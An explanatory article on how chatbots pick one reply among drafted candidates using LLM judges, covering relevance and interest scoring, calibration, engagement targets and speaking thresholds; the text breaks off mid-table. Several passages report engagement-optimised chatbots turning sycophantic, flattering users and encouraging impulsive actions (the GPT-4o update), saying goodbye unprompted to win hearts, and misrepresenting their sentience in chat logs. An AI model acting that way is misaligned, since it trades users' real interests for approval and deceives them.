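# Ranking chatbot replies by predicted relevance, and the calibration of a language model's scores for its own output

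## How a chatbot chooses one reply from several

A chatbot built on a large language model can draft several replies to a message before sending one. A language model scores each draft, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts. The score usually stands for relevance (how well the reply fits what the user said or needs) or interest (how likely the reply is to hold the user's attention or be worth saying). Often the same model writes and scores the drafts.

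From here on, "the prompt" means the user's message together with the conversation so far. "The candidates" are the draft replies to the same prompt. "The judge" is the language model that scores or compares the candidates, whether or not it wrote them.

### Where the candidates come from

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them. The software adds the token to the text, and the model repeats the step with the longer text as input.

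If z_i is the raw score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a reply about birdwatching has got as far as "Start at your local", and only three tokens are in the running: "park" with a raw score of 2, "library" with 1 and "pond" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "park" to 87%, and raising it to 2 brings "park" down to 51%. Many systems also apply top-p sampling, which *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines as drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, "pond" drops out.

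Drawing a different token can change the rest of a reply. A reply that continues with "park" will probably go on to walks and feeding spots, and one that continues with "library" to field guides. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of just 20 tokens, so two long replies to the same prompt will hardly ever match word for word. At a temperature of zero, however, the software always takes the most probable token, and the drafts come out the same or nearly the same. A system that chooses among different drafts therefore has to keep the temperature above zero.

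*LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool that measures how much a model's candidate replies differ by sending it the same prompt between three and twenty times. The tool can also vary the temperature. For one test prompt, the model wrote 456 words with a lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) of 48% at temperature 0, and 382 words with a diversity of 61% at temperature 2.

Replies with different wording can still express the same idea, though. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models fifty times each for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran nearly the same test on 15 newer models and dispute the two-group description. Of their 750 replies, 80.5% compared time to a river,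 and the rest were spread across many other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that changing the prompt's instructions reliably made replies more diverse.

Neither side disputes that one idea dominated, which is what matters for selection. The 80.5% figure pools all 15 models. If a single model behaved like the pool, four independent drafts would all use the river metaphor about 42% of the time, and the judge would be choosing between four versions of the same idea. Landesberg (2026) states in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that selection helps when quality varies among the candidates for a prompt and the judge can detect the variation.

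### From scores to a choice

Chatbots ranked candidate replies well before the present models existed. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams building conversational software, several modules of one chatbot would each propose a reply and a ranker would pick among them. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that some teams wrote the ranker as a set of rules, while others trained it on user ratings or on existing conversations such as Reddit threads. *Viola* (2021) describes a later entrant whose team could use a service that estimated five probabilities for each reply, including how likely it was to be on topic, to be interesting and to be erroneous. The team ranked replies by the probability of error because they had been advised that it agreed best with people's overall judgement of a reply.

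*An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Transformer Language Models for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2020) describes generating 32 candidate replies at once by giving a single model 32 copies of the same query. The researchers suggested ranking the candidates by the probability the model assigned to each. But even candidates with low scores were somewhat relevant to the query, and the researchers remarked that picking one at random also seemed to work.

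Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, name three usual ways of choosing a reply today: the writing model's own confidence, a judge, or a domain check, such as running code to see whether it works. Each can fail. For instance, a judge may give a high rating to an answer that breaks a requirement of the task. Domain checks are rarely available in open conversation, since advice about birdwatching, for example, can't be run like code to see whether it is good.

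The remaining ways to choose a reply are to use the model's confidence or a judge. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) computes confidence from the token probabilities that the model already produces while writing, which adds almost no computation. The method was tested on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong. A judge needs at least one more call to a model, but its instructions can specify the quality that matters, such as relevance, interest or something narrower.

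The instructions can put the question to the judge in three formats:

- **Pointwise scoring:** the judge sees one candidate at a time and gives it a number on a fixed scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical instruction, which asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written out before the score.
- **Pairwise scoring:** the judge sees two candidates and names the better one. To rank a longer list, the system has to combine many such verdicts, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions voting and tournaments as ways to do it.
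- **Listwise scoring:** the judge sees all the candidates together and rates them or puts them in order.

The formats require different numbers of model calls. Ranking four candidates takes four pointwise calls, six pairwise calls if every pair is compared once, or one listwise call. Ranking forty takes 40 pointwise calls but 780 pairwise calls. Pointwise scoring most naturally produces a score for each reply, and the example below uses it.

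In October 2026 OpenAI opened its Decisions API, a product built for judging, to all developers. It takes three types of question: yes or no, a choice among options, or a score (Willison, *Release*, 2026). It answers them up to ten times faster than the same underlying model does through the company's general interface, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). Willison gives the price as 10 cents per million tokens of input, with no charge for output. At that rate, scoring four candidates of 500 tokens each, prompt included, costs about a fiftieth of a cent, so cost is no longer much of a reason to send the first draft.

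Google followed with a rival service in November, and *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) advertises its decisions as "calibrated". Scores are calibrated when they match how often replies succeed, so that replies scored at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability of the scores to rank better candidates above worse ones.

Let x be the prompt and y_1, …, y_N the candidate replies. The judge gives candidate y the score s(x, y), and h(x, y) is the mean rating from people who read the same reply. Best-of-N selection sends the candidate with the largest s(x, y). The designers want the candidate with the largest h(x, y), but h is not available when the system chooses.

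When several candidate replies tie for the top score, the system needs a rule for choosing among them. Landesberg breaks ties at random and shows how they reduce quality, using an example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that could tell them apart would select the 0.90 candidate. If it gives all four the same top score, the system picks one at random, so the average quality is about 0.74 and generating three extra drafts brings no benefit.

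The gains can be large when the judge can tell the candidates apart. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew between 4 and 40 replies to open-ended questions in medicine and science, had a judge pick one, and had a separate, larger model grade the pick. The pick beat a single undirected reply in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. The average quality of the candidates stayed close to that of a single reply, so the improvement came from the selection. Two features of the set-up probably make the method look better than it is. The judge had a rubric for each question listing what a good answer should contain, and a chatbot has no such list for whatever a user types. The final grades also came from a model, so the gains are in s-like scores and may not carry over in full to h.

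Any sufficiently capable model can judge the candidate replies, including the model that wrote them. Having a model judge its own replies is called self-evaluation. It is convenient because the developer needs only one model and sends it a second request with different instructions. One concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants.

### An invented example

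This example and its numbers are made up. A user writes, "I live in the city centre and I'd like to take up birdwatching. How do I start?" The chatbot drafts four replies. The same model then scores each reply for relevance, one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 10. Afterwards, a group of people rates the four replies on the same scale.

| Candidate | What the reply does | Model score s(x, y) | Mean human rating h(x, y) |
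|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suggests an early visit to the nearest park with a pond and names five birds to look for | 8 | 7.0 |
| B | Lists binoculars, telescopes and cameras at several prices | 8 | 4.5 |
| C | Asks whether the user has a balcony or a park nearby, and gives one tip for each | 7 | 6.0 |
| D | Praises the hobby at length, in polished prose, with a little advice at the end | 9 | 5.5 |
| Mean | | 8.0 | 5.75 |

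The system sends D, which the judge scored highest. People rated D 5.5, just below the four candidates' average of 5.75, so on this prompt a random pick would have done slightly better in expectation. People rated A highest, at 7.0, but the judge gave it an 8, the same score it gave B, which people rated lowest.

The scores are also too high, averaging 8.0 against a human average of 5.75. A developer might correct this by subtracting the difference, 2.25, from every score. A and B would then score 5.75, C 4.75 and D 6.75, and the model's average would match the human average. The system would still send D, because it sends the reply with the highest score and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order. The individual scores would also still be wrong, with A and C 1.25 points below their human ratings and B and D 1.25 points above theirs.

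Four replies to one message prove nothing about judges in general, but the example separates four questions that real data tends to mix together. The first is whether the 9 that the judge gave D measures fit to the question, good prose, or some unintended blend. The second is whether a developer can trust the level of the score, so that a 9 from the judge means the same as a 9 from a person. The third is whether the order can still be right often enough to choose by if the level is off. The fourth is whether it matters that the judge scoring D had also written it.

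## What a relevance or interest score is meant to measure

An instruction that asks a judge to rate a reply for relevance leaves open what relevance is. A high rating could mean that the reply is on topic, that it meets the user's need, that it is correct, that it is interesting, or that it will keep the user talking. These qualities often go together, which makes it easy to run them into one number. But a reply can have one and lack another, as in these invented answers to the city-dweller who asked how to start birdwatching:

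| Reply | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of people enjoy birdwatching." | On topic | Doesn't help the user start |
| "Go to a park at midday, when birds are most active." | Answers the question | Wrong: most birds are busiest soon after dawn |
| "Go to a park early in the morning and take binoculars." | Correct and useful | Not very interesting |
| "A common swift can stay in the air for ten months." | Interesting and true | Doesn't help the user start |
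| "Nearly every beginner makes the same mistake. Shall I tell you what it is?" | Likely to get a response | Holds back the useful part |

The midday reply is hard to judge because a beginner would probably be happy with it until they had stood by an empty pond. Whether they say it met their need depends on whether you ask them now or next week. Keeping the user talking can also work against meeting the need, because someone who gets a complete answer may say thanks and leave.

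Search engineers have long had to separate being on topic from being useful. TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has people grade how well a text answers a query. Its passage-ranking task, which began in 2019, uses four grades:

- **0, irrelevant:** the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- **1, related:** the passage is on topic but does not answer the query.
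- **2, highly relevant:** the passage contains an answer, but the answer is unclear or buried in other material.
- **3, perfectly relevant:** the passage is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.

For statistics that require a yes-or-no judgement, the organisers count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant, so being on topic is not enough. On this scale, the remark about millions of birdwatchers would get a 1. Candidate D in the earlier example, which praised the hobby at length before giving a little advice, would get a 2, and candidate A, with its park, pond and five birds, would get a 3. The scale doesn't measure how interesting a reply is, so a chatbot that ranked replies only by this scale could be rather dull.

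### LaMDA's three labels

Google tried to make interest part of the ranking in LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Paid crowdworkers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation, and interesting (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). A sensible reply makes sense in context and does not contradict what came before.

The team needed the second question, whether a reply is specific, because a chatbot can be sensible while saying almost nothing. A simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models. If the user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is not specific because it would fit many conversations, but a reply that goes on to mention Eurovision songs is specific.

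A reply can be specific and still say little. For example, a chatbot asked how to throw a ball could say to pick it up and then throw it. The third label was meant to reward better replies, and raters gave it to those that would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that were unexpected, witty or insightful.

Five crowdworkers rated each reply, and the reply earned a label if at least three of them said it applied. If a rater did not find a reply sensible, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting for that rater, and a reply that was not specific could not count as interesting. Raters were also instructed to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, so the same label covered both coherence and correctness, and a factual error affected a rater's answer only if the rater noticed it.

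A reply can be specific and interesting but contain a mistake that is hard to notice. When one of the researchers asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft added that she had inspired the painter Miró. But Miró's career ran from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. Google handled such errors separately from the ranking, by having the model send queries to a search system and rewrite the draft. In this case, the model replaced the claim about Miró with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

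The same network generated the replies and rated them. Google trained it on text that contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality, and a rating of 1 or 0, in that order. To score a new reply, the software appended the name of the quality and read off the probability that the network gave to the desired rating. This took little extra compute, because the network had already processed the conversation and the reply and had only a few more tokens to process. The method is a form of self-evaluation, but the network had the advantage of training on thousands of human ratings of exactly these qualities, which a general-purpose model lacks when someone simply asks it for a score out of ten.

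Selection then took two steps. The software threw out every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that the reply would earn the label. Because safety is a filter and not a term in the sum, no amount of wit can make up for a reply that fails it. Sensibleness has no such protection, but it does have three times the weight. Suppose a solid reply has probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20, and a witty but riskier one has 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62. The formula gives them 3.60 and 3.40, so the user gets the solid reply. With equal weights the totals would be 1.80 and 2.00, and the user would get the witty one. Thoppilan and colleagues say only that the triple weight worked well across their measures. A comedy chatbot might reasonably want a different one.

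On a test of 1,477 short dialogues, raters found 92.3% of the largest model's replies sensible, 79.0% specific and 25.7% interesting. Before the extra training and the new ranking, the figures were 80.2%, 49.8% and 15.8%. It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from the ranking, because Google had also used the rating predictions to pick 800,000 good dialogue turns out of 2.5 million and trained the model on them. The earlier version also already chose among 16 candidates, by their probability and length.

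Interest also improved the least with a bigger model. Among the fully trained versions, sensibleness rose from 81.8% at 2 billion parameters to 92.3% at 137 billion, while interest rose only from 23.4% to 25.7%.

LaMDA's replies were rated more interesting than the crowdworkers' own. The researchers warn that this may be a weak baseline, since the crowdworkers had little training and little incentive to write well, and other crowdworkers often didn't rate their replies as interesting. LaMDA's lead is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with someone who was trying to be interesting.

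The evaluation service that the *Viola* team used in the Alexa Prize gave each reply five probabilities, including separate ones for being comprehensible and for being engaging. The team found it hard to tell which probability, or which combination, matched its own judgement. Choosing the reply with the lowest probability of error barely helped. In the team's test conversations, that reply was good 57.3% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a random pick.

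The team later replaced the service with a ranker trained on its own labels of "good" and "bad" replies, which picked a good one 69.5% of the time. A "good" reply could still be false, because the ranker had no way to check facts and the annotators were therefore told to assume that every reply was true. Five separately named probabilities are tidier than one blended score, but each may not measure the quality it is named for.

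*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (2017) describes another chatbot's ranker, which was trained on an even looser target. A reply was labeled good if the user rated the whole conversation 4 or 5, and bad if the user rated it 1 or 2. The ranker could tell the two groups apart 69.4% of the time. But a dull reply in a highly rated conversation was still labeled good, so this accuracy may overstate how well the ranker could spot a good reply among several to the same message.

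### Interesting to whom

LaMDA's raters judged whether a reply would catch "someone's" attention, rather than the particular user's. That user might already know all about a topic such as Japanese flower arrangement, or have no interest in it. A chatbot's interest score is meant to predict one person's interest, and a majority vote of strangers is only a proxy for that.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with college-level mathematics and 12 language models to rate how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100. The models matched people's average ratings fairly well, with an R² (the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other predicts) of about 0.48 to 0.78. The R² between two halves of the human group was only 0.72.

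No single model matched the spread of human ratings as closely as two random halves of the human group matched each other. The halves were 9.5 points apart, measured by how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread into the other's. Single models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human group, and GPT-5, one of the strongest in the test, was 21.2 points away. Pooling the ratings of several models reduced the distance to about 9 points.

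An average score can be wrong for every user, which matters when a chatbot uses scores to select a reply. If half of all users would give a reply 90 for interest and the other half would give it 10, a judge that predicts 50 has the mean right but is off by 40 points for every user. Pooling models would show that opinion is split, but the chatbot would still have to infer which half its user belongs to, perhaps from earlier in the conversation.

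Mishra and colleagues also found that the models' interest ratings tended to closely track their difficulty ratings. The R² between the two averaged 0.47 for an individual person, but was 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. Noise in individual people's ratings may explain some of that gap. The study also used mathematics problems, and difficulty is seldom an obvious proxy for interest in chat. Still, a judge can get close to the average human rating while following a simpler rule than people do.

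Even the strangers' opinion is an unreliable target if it depends on how the question is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote each question for the judges, including whether a reply is interesting, in five ways that human annotators considered largely equivalent. They measured agreement between a model's answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The five models averaged 0.39 on interest, ranging from 0.15 to 0.55. Repeating a question word for word gave 0.89, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. People who worked from the varied wordings reached 0.80 across the tasks in the study. The models were more consistent when judging whether an answer was grounded in the evidence supplied (0.69), perhaps because that question leaves less to interpretation.

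One way around asking people what is interesting is to watch what they do. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, trained a family of rankers called DialogRPT on 133 million pairs of comments, mostly from the discussion site Reddit. Three of the rankers predicted different reactions: how many direct replies a comment would get, how long the longest chain of replies below it would be, and its upvotes minus its downvotes. The researchers gave them five possible answers to "I love NLP!" (NLP is natural language processing, the field that language models come from):

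| Answer | Direct replies | Length of chain | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too!" | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| Says it is useful and increasingly powerful | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 |
| Asks how it works | 0.644 | **0.696** | 0.348 |
| Asks for a good review paper | **0.687** | 0.562 | 0.332 |
| Offers a free textbook | 0.319 | 0.409 | **0.612** |

"Me too!" comes last on all three measures, and it would also fail LaMDA's test of specificity. A different reply comes first on each measure. Many people can briefly answer the request for a review paper, the question about how NLP works invites a longer discussion, and people can be grateful for a free textbook without having anything to add.

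The real Reddit data shows the same split. Direct replies and chain length had a rank correlation of 0.86, but neither had a correlation above 0.35 with upvotes. These counts are also imperfect measures of quality, because early comments and comments in busy forums get higher counts on all three. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other.

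They then asked people which of two machine-written replies they would rather send or receive, and fitted a weight to each prediction. The weights were 1.0 for upvotes, 0.48 for chain length and −0.50 for direct replies. The researchers read the negative weight as a preference for replies that do not address too broad an audience. This makes sense, because "Can anyone recommend a review paper?" is an odd thing to say to one person. However, direct replies and chain length are so closely related that their separate weights may not be very stable, and I would not draw conclusions from the minus sign.

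### Engagement and approval as targets

A chatbot company can record what its own users do, and a target based on those records is closer to the particular person. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, the system generated four candidate replies, and a small model trained on past conversations picked one. The researchers tested three targets for that model on separate groups of new users over 30 days, and compared each group with users whose chatbot did no ranking.

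Picking the reply most likely to keep the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of users who came back on day 30, by 12.1%. Picking the reply that the user was least likely to reject by asking for another version made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%, so people evidently came back for reasons other than having had a long chat. Combining the two targets raised retention by 30.3%. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points, so the second target's advantage over the first is fairly solid, but the combined target's advantage over the second is less certain.

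Users' behaviour also depends on things other than a reply's content. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. Explicit ratings varied little, with 84.3% at the maximum of four stars, and a model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji on a reply. Meta then trained the chatbot on replies that scored well on a mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. The model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

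With the most weight on hearts, the chatbot received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Only about one message in a thousand had received a heart before, so the gain was roughly three hearts per 10,000 messages. With less weight on hearts, the chatbot received 9.7% more of them and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

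The chatbot had also started saying goodbye more often, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Some of these replies answered messages that gave no sign of leaving, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. Chai's first target would instead favour replies that keep people typing. Product teams could call a prediction of either hearts or continued chatting an engagement score, but the two could favour different replies. For the birdwatching message, a judge that predicts continued chatting would probably favour candidate C, which asks about a balcony or a park, while one that predicts hearts might favour D, which offers praise.

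*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) uses "engagement" in another sense, to mean the user's reaction after the interaction as it relates to the conversation's purpose, such as giving emotional support or persuading someone to back a good cause. This at least ties the score to a goal, although in persuasion the goal belongs to the chatbot's side.

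Longer conversations can also be associated with behavior that a developer would not want to encourage. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and users already inclined to keep talking may draw out such messages. The logs also come from research on delusional spirals, so ordinary chats may differ. But even if such messages don't cause longer conversations, a judge trained to predict conversation length from data with the same pattern would tend to score a declaration of love above a sensible answer.

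Asking users directly whether they liked a reply avoids some of these problems but has caused others. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals for the update. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

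OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and began withdrawing it three days later. Its first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users give a thumbs-up based on how a reply feels when they read it, and an agreeable reply can feel good well before its advice has had time to fail. Better feedback would not solve another problem described in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. The company has since committed to holding back a release when testers' impressions or other indirect evidence point to a problem,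 even if users in trials prefer the new version.

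## When the order of the scores is enough and when their level matters

In the birdwatching example, subtracting 2.25 from every score corrected the average, but the chatbot still sent the same reply. The same happens when a developer applies any strictly increasing function f to every score, because a higher score always stays higher. If s(x, a) > s(x, b), then f(s(x, a)) > f(s(x, b)), so the top candidate stays on top. Such a function might halve the scores or move them all closer to 10, and the user would still see the same reply.

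A standard formula, which Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use in *Whether or Where?*, extends this to the average quality of the chosen replies. Imagine lining up all the replies a model might write to a prompt in order of score. Let u be a reply's position in the line, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the replies at that position. The average quality under best-of-N selection is then

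V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

where N u^(N−1) is the probability density for the position of the top reply among N random drafts. The formula contains positions but no scores, so two judges that produce the same order give the same result. It also shows which part of the order counts most. With 4 candidates, the chosen reply comes from the top quarter of the line 68% of the time. With 64, it comes from the top 1% nearly half of the time.

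The change must be strictly increasing and the same for all the candidates for a prompt, although it can differ between prompts. Rounding to whole numbers is not strictly increasing, because it turns both 7.6 and 8.4 into 8. A judge that adds one point to every reply about birds and three to every reply about tax will choose just as well as one that adds nothing.

A score's level matters when a system compares it with a fixed threshold or with a score from a different source, adds it to another score, or shows it to the user.

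### Comparing a score with a threshold

Suppose a chatbot in a group chat drafts three remarks and posts the best one only if a judge scores it at least 7. The judge gives them 8, 6 and 5, while people would give them 6, 4 and 3. The judge has the order right, but the chatbot posts a remark when it should have stayed quiet. Subtracting 2 from the scores would fix this, and so would raising the threshold to 9. A developer can therefore use uncalibrated scores by finding the right threshold on the judge's scale. But no single threshold will work well if the judge adds two points on one topic and none on another.

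The best threshold for believing an answer can change a lot when a model is overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's confidence in its answers and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The AI was right half of the time. In the standard version of the task, the best threshold was 50% confidence. In an overconfident version, right and wrong answers were just as easy to tell apart, but the best threshold was 75%. Someone who kept using the 50% threshold in that version would have believed about half of the wrong answers, compared with about 2% at the 75% threshold.

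Some systems let a small model answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise pass the question to a larger model. If the confidence is calibrated, the threshold is easy to choose, because fewer than 10% of the answers with a confidence above 90% should be wrong. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that this worked for most of the models and benchmarks it tested, after the researchers recalibrated each model's confidence on about 300 examples. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that without calibration, no formula links a threshold to an error rate. The alternative rule it proposes needs a finite set of possible answers, which open conversation does not have.

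Developers can also find a threshold by trial on labelled examples. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 for a system that scores educational assessments and, for each family of models, chose the cheapest threshold that kept the system's agreement score within 0.02 of the large model's. With Claude models, the combined system cost 76% less than using the large model for everything. But a developer who switches to another model has to repeat the search, because the same confidence may mean something different.

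### Inner Thoughts: whether to speak in a group chat

It is harder to set a threshold for speaking, because there is no answer key for when someone should have joined a conversation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, began by studying how people decide. They had 24 participants, in groups of three, hold four ten-minute text chats. Afterwards the participants went through each chat message by message and explained when they had wanted to say something, and why they had or hadn't said it. The researchers drew eight criteria from these explanations:

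| Criterion | Mentions | Example of a reason to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 77 | The topic touches on one's own knowledge or experience |
| Information gap | 33 | Something is missing or unclear |
| Balance | 33 | A quieter member could use some encouragement |
| Coherence | 30 | The thought builds on the last message |
| Dynamics | 30 | The conversation has paused |
| Expected impact | 23 | The thought could deepen the discussion |
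| Originality | 16 | Nobody has made the point yet |
| Urgency | 14 | A misunderstanding needs correcting now |

Relevance came up more than twice as often as any other reason, but it may not be twice as important, since a reason can be easy to mention and still have little effect on the decision.

The agent that Liu and colleagues built drafts several short "thoughts" whenever someone posts a message or nobody has posted for ten seconds. A language model uses the eight criteria to rate, from 1 to 5, the agent's motivation to express each thought. A rating of 1 means the agent would stay silent even if invited to speak, 3 means it has no preference between speaking and staying silent, and 5 means it would interrupt someone.

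The software then averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model gives it. If the model puts 30% on a rating of 3, 60% on 4 and 10% on 5, the thought scores 3.8. The software also multiplies the score by 1.02 for every step since the agent last spoke, so a longer silence makes the agent slightly more likely to speak.

What the agent does with the scores depends on whose turn it is:

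- **The agent's turn:** if someone has addressed the agent, it expresses its highest-scored thought, however low the score. Only the order matters here.
- **Anyone's turn:** the best thought has to reach a speaking threshold. If none does, the agent may still make a quick, less considered remark.
- **Someone else's turn:** the best thought has to reach a higher interruption threshold.

In a study with 12 people, the researchers compared versions of the agent with different settings. An "active contributor" had a speaking threshold of 3.59 and a "selective participant" had one of 4.09. The active contributor would share the thought that scored 3.8, but the selective participant would wait until four steps of silence had raised the score to 4.11. Because the thresholds are only half a point apart, a judge that scored half a point too high would make the selective participant share its considered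 thoughts about as readily as the active contributor.

Six of the 12 people liked the active contributor best, four preferred a third version that talked almost constantly, and two chose the selective participant. The versions also differed in tone and in how often they made quick remarks, so the threshold may not explain the preference. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error and acknowledge that this made the agent's behaviour inconsistent. It sometimes missed a chance to speak because the score was too low, and at other times interrupted too abruptly.

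To counter inflated scores, Liu and colleagues had the model name up to two reasons for expressing a thought and then up to two reasons against before rating it. They remark that this made the model overrate thoughts less, but they give no figures. Uniform overrating makes the agent talk too much when the threshold is fixed, though it would do no harm if the agent only had to pick its best thought.

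To evaluate the method, the researchers simulated 100 conversations among AI participants, half with Inner Thoughts and half with a baseline. Ten people each watched five pairs of conversations and said which of each pair felt more natural and human-like. They chose Inner Thoughts in 82% of the 50 comparisons.

This is good evidence for the system as a whole but weak evidence for the score. In the baseline, a model predicted who would speak next, and that participant replied from a fixed persona. The Inner Thoughts participants also retrieved memories and drafted their thoughts in advance, so they may have had better things to say regardless of the scores. A test of the score would keep the same thoughts and compare the agent with one that spoke just as often but at random moments.

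*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) objects that Inner Thoughts reduces motivation to a single number. A score of 4 could indeed come from an urgent correction or a pleasant anecdote, and one might want different thresholds for the two. But even with a richer description of its motivation, the agent would still have to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to speak.

### The same scale in a game of Werewolf

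In *Beyond What to Say*, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf. Talking too much can give a player away, and silence looks suspicious. The researchers kept the 1-to-5 scale but replaced the criteria with six of their own, including strategic value and the risk of exposure. They set the thresholds at 4.0 for speaking and 4.3 for interrupting. These thresholds were again chosen from experience, not by a systematic search.

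Tanaka and colleagues' numbers are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. They used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had it write a decimal score itself, so a 4.0 may not indicate the same eagerness to speak. They also told the model to use the full range and not to default to scores between 3 and 4, but in an example they print from one game, thoughts still received scores such as 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4. When scores are this close to the speaking threshold, small changes in level have large effects. In that game, the player George broke a silence with a thought that scored 4.4. If the model had scored everything half a point lower, that thought would have fallen short of the threshold.

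Ten people each watched six games, three played by the new system and three by a baseline that spoke at random 30% of the time when the turn was open to anyone. The new system had higher average ratings on all six measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people preferred the baseline, three preferred the new system and three rated them equal. With only ten raters, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

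The most common complaint about the new system was that players did not answer direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the system was too slow because it made five model calls per decision, compared with the baseline's two. They also note that their method changes both what the players say and when they say it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. Like the original, the Werewolf study therefore leaves open whether the score itself identifies good moments to speak.

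### Adding scores together

A system that cares about both relevance and interest may add the two scores and send the reply with the highest total. LaMDA's ranking formula was a weighted sum of this kind. Inflation in one component can then change the winner even if that component still has every reply in the right order. In this invented case, one reply gives the new birdwatcher plain advice, and the other gives less advice but includes a surprising fact about swifts:

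| Reply | Relevance | Interest | Total | Inflated interest | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 8 | 4 | 12 | 7 | **15** |
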